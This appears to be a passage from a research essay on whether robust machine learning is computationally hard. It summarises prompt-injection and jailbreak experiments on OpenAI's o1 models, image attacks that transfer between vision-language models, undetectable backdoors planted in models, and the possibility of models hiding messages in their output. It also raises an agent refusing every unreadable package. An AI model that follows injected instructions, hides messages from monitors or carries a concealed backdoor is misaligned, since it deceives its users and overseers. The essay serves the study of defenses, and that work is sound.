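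The computation may still be infeasible. With 60,000 samples, there are 2^60,000 subsets. A random selection of subsets is enough, but the number needed can be exponential in d. Montasser independently found the same sample bound slightly earlier in 2026 and showed that, for some classes, every learner that uses the fitting procedure as a black box must call it about that many times. A single fit can also be intractable, as in the 2019 task with a pseudorandom function. That task has one robust rule for each n-bit key, so the VC dimension is at most n.

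### Signatures as a defense

Limits on computation can also hinder the attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a classifier that an attacker with unlimited time can fool by slightly changing the input, but an efficient attacker cannot.

They use digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message.

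Suppose changing 20 bits of a photo is enough to fool some classifier. In the new task, every photo comes with its signature and the verification key. The new classifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it gives the old classifier's answer, and otherwise it reports tampering.

Each photo comes with its own fresh pair of keys, so the learner needs no information beyond the samples. This creates an opening for the attacker, who could alter the photo, sign it with a new key, and replace the verification key with a matching one. An error-correcting code around the verification key prevents this. Say that the encoded key has 20,000 bits and the code repairs up to 1,000 errors, while the signature has 300 bits:

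- An efficient attacker who may change 1,000 bits cannot replace the key, because the classifier would recover the original. To get an altered photo accepted, the attacker would have to forge a signature.
- An attacker with unlimited time changes 20 bits of the photo and tries signatures until one is valid. This takes at most 320 changed bits.

The gap between efficient and unlimited attackers widens as the inputs get longer. Efficient attackers fail even when they can change a fixed fraction of the encoded key's length, while an unlimited attacker has to replace the signature, whose length grows much more slowly.

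The protection covers only small changes made after signing. An attacker allowed to submit any input can generate a new key pair and sign any photo. An attacker can also make the classifier reject a genuine photo by damaging its signature, but the definition does not count this as a successful attack.

Garg and colleagues give a second construction for classifiers that always have to answer, such as one that reads traffic signs. Inputs with the answer 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with the answer 0 contain copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage every copy to change a 1 into a 0, and forge a signature to change a 0 into a 1. An attacker with unlimited time can forge signatures, which makes the classifier wrong on half of all inputs. Unlike the first construction, this one does not protect an existing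 classifier, because the answer is just whether the signature is valid.

Any such defense requires some computational hardness. Given a classifier and an input, one can write the search for a small change that fools the classifier as a 3-SAT problem. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then many of these problems have solutions that no efficient algorithm finds. Garg and colleagues amplify this gap to generate problems that almost always have a solution but that efficient algorithms almost never solve. They leave open whether this implies one-way functions, which would let someone generate a hard problem together with its solution, because their method doesn't provide the solution.

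Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had earlier found a setting where hardness cannot give the defender this kind of advantage. As Garg and colleagues describe the result, it applies when the parts of an input are statistically independent and the attacker is limited in how many parts it can change. A polynomial-time attacker can then find adversarial examples by changing only a vanishing share of the parts. The result does not cover the signature defense, because the signature depends on the photo. The pixels of a photo also depend on one another, so the result does not rule out a computational defense for ordinary images, though nobody has constructed one.

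## What the results say about real models

If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time training method, existing or future, can produce a robust model for every learnable task for which one exists. All such methods fail on the 2019 task with a pseudorandom function. The 2026 task with an encrypted label similarly rules out a general defense against natural-looking inputs. A guarantee of robustness must therefore assume something about the task, for example that its rules are simple and easy to fit to samples.

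The results also imply that a defense can fail without being badly engineered. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who told an audience that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". If the field had been working on tasks like the ones built from encryption, better engineering would not have helped.

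But a long run of failures can also have a much simpler cause, the type of model. Bubeck and colleagues cite an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained neural networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a sphere of a different radius. The networks had adversarial examples for most points, even though measuring the distance from the center solves the task robustly.

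### From built tasks to natural ones

Neither consequence implies that recognizing photographs or reading email is a hard task of this kind. The theorems prove that some hard tasks exist. Ordinary learning theory has had similar results since Kearns and Valiant, and neural networks have still learned to recognize faces and translate between languages.

The theorems are difficult even to state for a natural task like image classification, which is a single fixed task. The definitions choose the task at random, because otherwise some circuit would already contain the right rule. If people classify images robustly, and a circuit of some size could do the same computation, then no attack defeats every circuit of that size. To call image classification hard to learn, one has to treat it as one draw from a family of possible tasks, and it isn't obvious what else the family would contain.

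The results also don't show that attacks found in practice work because of computational hardness. In the constructed tasks, the attacker needs no access to any model. It sets one bit to 0 or replaces a ciphertext, and this keeps working even if the defender trains on as many attacked inputs as it can process. Many practical attacks instead adjust an input step by step until a particular model fails. Zaremba and colleagues compare defending language models to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers then find new ones. If training on an attack's outputs stops it, the attack wasn't exploiting the kind of hardness that Degwekar and colleagues define.

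### People as evidence

People seem to classify images robustly, and quickly enough that Degwekar and colleagues count them as efficient robust classifiers. If that is right, we can't explain image models' lack of robustness by saying that no robust classifier exists, or that one exists but takes too long to run.

Even if an efficient robust classifier exists, a learner may not be able to find it. In the pseudorandom-function task, anyone with the key can classify efficiently and robustly, but learning to do so without the key is infeasible. Human vision is partly a product of evolution, so people may have inherited some of what a program would have to learn from labeled photographs.

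The evidence from people is also weaker than it looks. The correct answer for a photo is usually whatever people say it is, so they are right almost by definition. Researchers also can't attack a person the way they attack a network, by computing how each pixel affects the output and adjusting the image accordingly.

The argument is even weaker for text, and for attackers who can send any input. Fraudulent emails deceive people every day, so a robust classifier that uses only the email itself may not exist, even in principle.

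### Natural tasks with encrypted parts

On an optimistic reading of the converse theorem, an efficient learner can find a robust classifier for any natural task that has one. This reading is fairly persuasive for photographs, since nobody designed them to hide anything.

That argument is much less persuasive for models that handle text and code, because people deliberately put encrypted material into both, such as email attachments and files in software packages. If many legitimate packages contain encrypted files, an AI agent deciding whether a package is safe to install cannot tell by inspecting it whether it contains an encrypted program that will do harm once a key arrives.

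Some natural tasks almost certainly have cryptographic parts. The practical damage may be limited, though, because the agent can refuse to install any package it cannot read. Gluch and colleagues would not count this as a defense, since the agent would refuse legitimate packages as often as malicious ones, but a company might still accept that tradeoff.

Encrypted parts also can't explain failures on inputs that contain nothing encrypted. A person who finds an instruction hidden in a web page to mislead an agent can usually read it and see what it is for. People can usually still recognize the object in an attacked photo, too.

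An encoded instruction can mislead a model only if the model can decode it. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the British government's AI institute, similarly questions whether a model could learn cryptographically strong methods for hiding messages in its own output, and whether training would encourage it to. These methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model has for such a computation. This limit on depth matters less for an agent that can write and run a decryption program.

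Two related results concern specially constructed models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect.

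Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed like a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The precedent seems relevant when an attacker can choose part of the system, such as someone who maliciously trains a model or creates an encrypted file. It is less relevant to photographs, because an attacker can't control what natural photos look like or what their correct labels are.

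### How robust image classifiers are now

If image classification were as hard as the built tasks, every trained model would do no better than guessing under attack. Current models do much better than that. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 models from the leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. All of them had gone through adversarial training. The leaderboard tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that search for small changes to each test image. The most robust model in each category had these scores:

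| Image collection | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack | Random guessing | Best ordinary model, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per color value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 10% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 10% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per color value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per color value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 0.1% | 91.0% |

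The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so higher scores may be possible today. In 2018, the best defense correctly classified fewer than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

These figures bear directly on the theorems about small changes. Unless some attack is far stronger than AutoAttack, they show that CIFAR-10 isn't hard in the strict sense, in which one attack reduces every learner to guessing. CIFAR-10 also differs from the tasks with a label bit, where a learner that ignores the bit has nothing else it can use. The best robust CIFAR-10 model had to rely much less on fragile cues, but it still recognizes 93.6% of the original images, so most of what distinguishes a cat from a truck is both robust and learnable.

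Robust learning could still be hard in a weaker sense, with no efficient learner able to get much beyond, say, 80% robust accuracy. We can't determine this from the leaderboard, because AutoAttack tailors its changes to each model. The best model misclassifies altered versions of a quarter of the test images, but another model might classify those same altered images correctly.

Bunzel also found that robust models lose between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average, depending on the category, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. In the built tasks, the owner of the key has no such loss. The loss alone is only weak evidence about computational hardness, since it could also arise because the cues that are hard to tamper with contain less information.

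### Too little data, or fragile features

The main rival explanations don't involve cryptography. One is that robust learning needs more data. But Bubeck and colleagues' sample bound also covers inputs that a neural network could generate from random numbers, which plausibly describes photographs. For such inputs, a learner with unlimited time needs relatively few samples to find a robust classifier, if one exists.

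In practice, more data and larger models still improve robustness. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Wang and colleagues that reaches 71% accuracy on ImageNet images attacked with changes of up to 4/255. It has about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, and improved on earlier work by more than 10 points. This suggests that the best leaderboard scores aren't near a computational limit. However, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites Bartoldson and colleagues, who concluded that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient.

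The sample bound is compatible with these experiments because it doesn't limit how long the search takes. A learner that lacks the compute for the search may need more data instead. If so, the shortage of data would be partly a computational problem.

The other rival explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can destroy. A model trained only for accuracy will use such patterns, and an attacker can then alter them. Gluch and colleagues point out that this would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data would pick up the same fragile patterns.

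This explanation is compatible with the cryptographic one, because the label bit is an extreme case of a predictive but fragile feature. It explains why an ordinary model fails, while the cryptographic part of a constructed task explains why no learner can do better by using the rest of the input. For images, there is good evidence that ordinary models fail because they rely on fragile features, but little evidence that no learner could do better.

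### How far attacks transfer

Attacks made for one model often fool others, but this doesn't necessarily mean that one attack works against every model. Tramèr and colleagues suggested in 2017 that if two models are accurate on a task but not robust, adversarial examples for one should also work on the other. According to Głuch and colleagues, the 2017 paper also showed that this isn't true in general and limited the claim to models of the same class.

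Attack-Bard is a test set of 200 photos that Dong and colleagues altered in 2023 to fool Google's chatbot Bard, changing each color value by at most 16/255. They computed the changes using substitute models whose internals they could see. The altered photos also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time.

McDonald and colleagues gave the original and altered photos to five other models that take both images and text. Each model had to choose the right label from a list of 30, or from a list of 1,000 for the two largest models. They repeated the test after asking the models to reason before answering:

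| Model | Adversarial training | Original photos | Altered photos | Original, with reasoning | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | No | 63.5% | 27.0% | 68.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | No | 57.0% | 13.0% | 67.5% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | No | 69.5% | 38.0% | 82.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% | 56.0% | 71.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 62.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

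The attack transfers very well to the models without adversarial training, including two that are much larger than the rest. Qwen loses more than three quarters of its accuracy. But the attack has no measurable effect on the last model, which its developers trained on attacked images from the start. With only 200 photos, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

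A transferable attack, as the theorems define it, must fool every defender within the budget, but this one fails against an existing, relatively small model. Its success against the others fits the fragile-feature explanation better. The experiment also tests only half of the definition, since nobody checked whether a detector could tell the altered photos from natural ones.

McDonald and colleagues didn't adapt the photos to any of their five models, so a stronger attack might fool the hardened model as well. For classification tasks, the theorem on attacks and defenses guarantees that one side wins if its budget is about the square of the other's, but it doesn't establish which side wins for photographs.

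### Experiments with more computation at inference time

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models resist attacks better when they use more computation on each input. This can't work for every task, since no polynomial amount of computation is enough for the task with the encrypted label.

Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers. An attacker filled that space with text meant to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks were long lists of examples with the wrong answers the attacker wanted. In others, a second model made up to 25 attempts, using its earlier failures to improve.

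At any given attack strength, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker put instructions into a web page the model was reading. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning the model was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed. When Zaremba and colleagues tried the successful prompts at the other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

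More reasoning did not always help much. When the attacker could rephrase a harmful request, the attack succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to vague rules, because a harmless-looking version of the request may not break any rule. Some prompts caused the models to reason less, which made them easier to fool. On Attack-Bard, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate against a version of o1 that accepts images, but only from 46% to 39%.

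Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test with 12 open models, which they forced to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). When reasoning length rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of an attacker's hidden instructions in its data that the model QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference for directly harmful requests.

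The result reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning itself contained unwanted content, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Their explanation is that each additional token is another chance for unwanted content to appear. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the probability of revealing it would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always help, because a model that calls external tools while it reasons can do damage before it gives a final answer.

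McDonald and colleagues think that extra computation mainly helps models whose training already covered something similar to the attacked inputs. In one experiment, they altered a photo of a soccer ball step by step until the model called it a cube. The prompt told the model to trust an accompanying text over the image, and the text, which described a round ball, appeared up to five times. They ran 12 versions of this test on the color, shape and texture of different objects, with changes of up to 64/255. The average number of steps the attacker needed was:

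| Model | Without the text | With the text five times |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Repeating a sentence is a crude way to add computation, and it also gives the model a stronger hint, so these numbers don't show that the added computation made the difference. It is also unclear whether the most robust model's answer should count as an error when the attack on it succeeded, because the ball in the picture had become visibly box-shaped and a person might have hesitated too.

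The Attack-Bard scores also allow a different interpretation from McDonald and colleagues'. Reasoning raised the most robust model's accuracy by 11 points on altered photos and by 10.5 points on the originals, so it probably made the model a better classifier overall, and the resistance to the attack probably came from training. For Llama, reasoning added 5 points on the original photos and almost nothing on the altered ones.

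Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study that gives reason for caution about the experiments. Croce and colleagues examined earlier image defenses that do extra computation on each input. Once the attacks accounted for this, none of the defenses did better than models without the extra computation, and all of them cost more to run.

The experiments also bear on whether the tested attacks could be transferable in the sense of the theorems. An attack that almost stops working when the same model thinks for longer doesn't defeat every efficient defender, so it isn't transferable in this sense. Simple injected instructions seem to fail in this way when the rules are clear. The question remains open for altered images and for requests that exploit vague rules.

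### What would show that a natural task is hard

More broken defenses wouldn't be enough, because each of them might have a weakness of its own. The definition of Degwekar and colleagues suggests a better experiment:

1. Someone publishes an efficient program that alters natural images and never changes it afterwards.
2. People, or some other reliable judge, still label about 99% of the altered images correctly.
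3. Researchers may study the program, generate as many altered images as they can afford and train any model on them, with the correct labels.
4. After years of serious effort, every model is still far less accurate than the people.

The gap in the last step wouldn't have to be large. By the argument behind the converse theorem, anyone able to invert the combined process of producing and altering an image could label altered images with at most twice the error of the best classifier, however many labels there are. If people are right 99% of the time, anyone who could invert the process would be right at least 98% of the time. So if no efficient learner could get above 90%, the process would be a one-way function, provided that an efficient program can generate the images. The theorem needs a family of tasks with longer and longer inputs, but the same test makes sense at a fixed size.

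Websites ran something like this experiment for years by using distorted letters to keep out automated programs. The letters were meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, but machines eventually learned to read them, so the optimistic reading was right in this case.

Even if all models failed the test, that would be evidence of hardness, not proof. Similarly, cryptographers trust that factoring is hard because many people have tried and failed to find a fast method. A reduction from a problem such as learning with errors would be more convincing, but it needs a mathematical description of the natural inputs, which doesn't exist for photographs or email.

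If attackers may send any input, the experiment must also require that no detector flags their inputs noticeably more or less often than natural ones. Głuch and colleagues propose searching for such attacks by having neural networks play the game between attackers and defenders. Existing algorithms for large games start with a few strategies on each side and keep adding good responses to the other side's current mixture of strategies. Bose and colleagues did something similar in 2020 by training a network to produce inputs that fool a whole class of classifiers.

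If this search found a defense that held up against new attackers, that would be good evidence that the task isn't hard at that budget. If it ended with an undefeated attacker, the result would be harder to interpret, because the defenders' training might have missed a good defense. For example, in the experiment with the two spheres, training produced networks with adversarial examples for most points, even though a simple robust rule existed.
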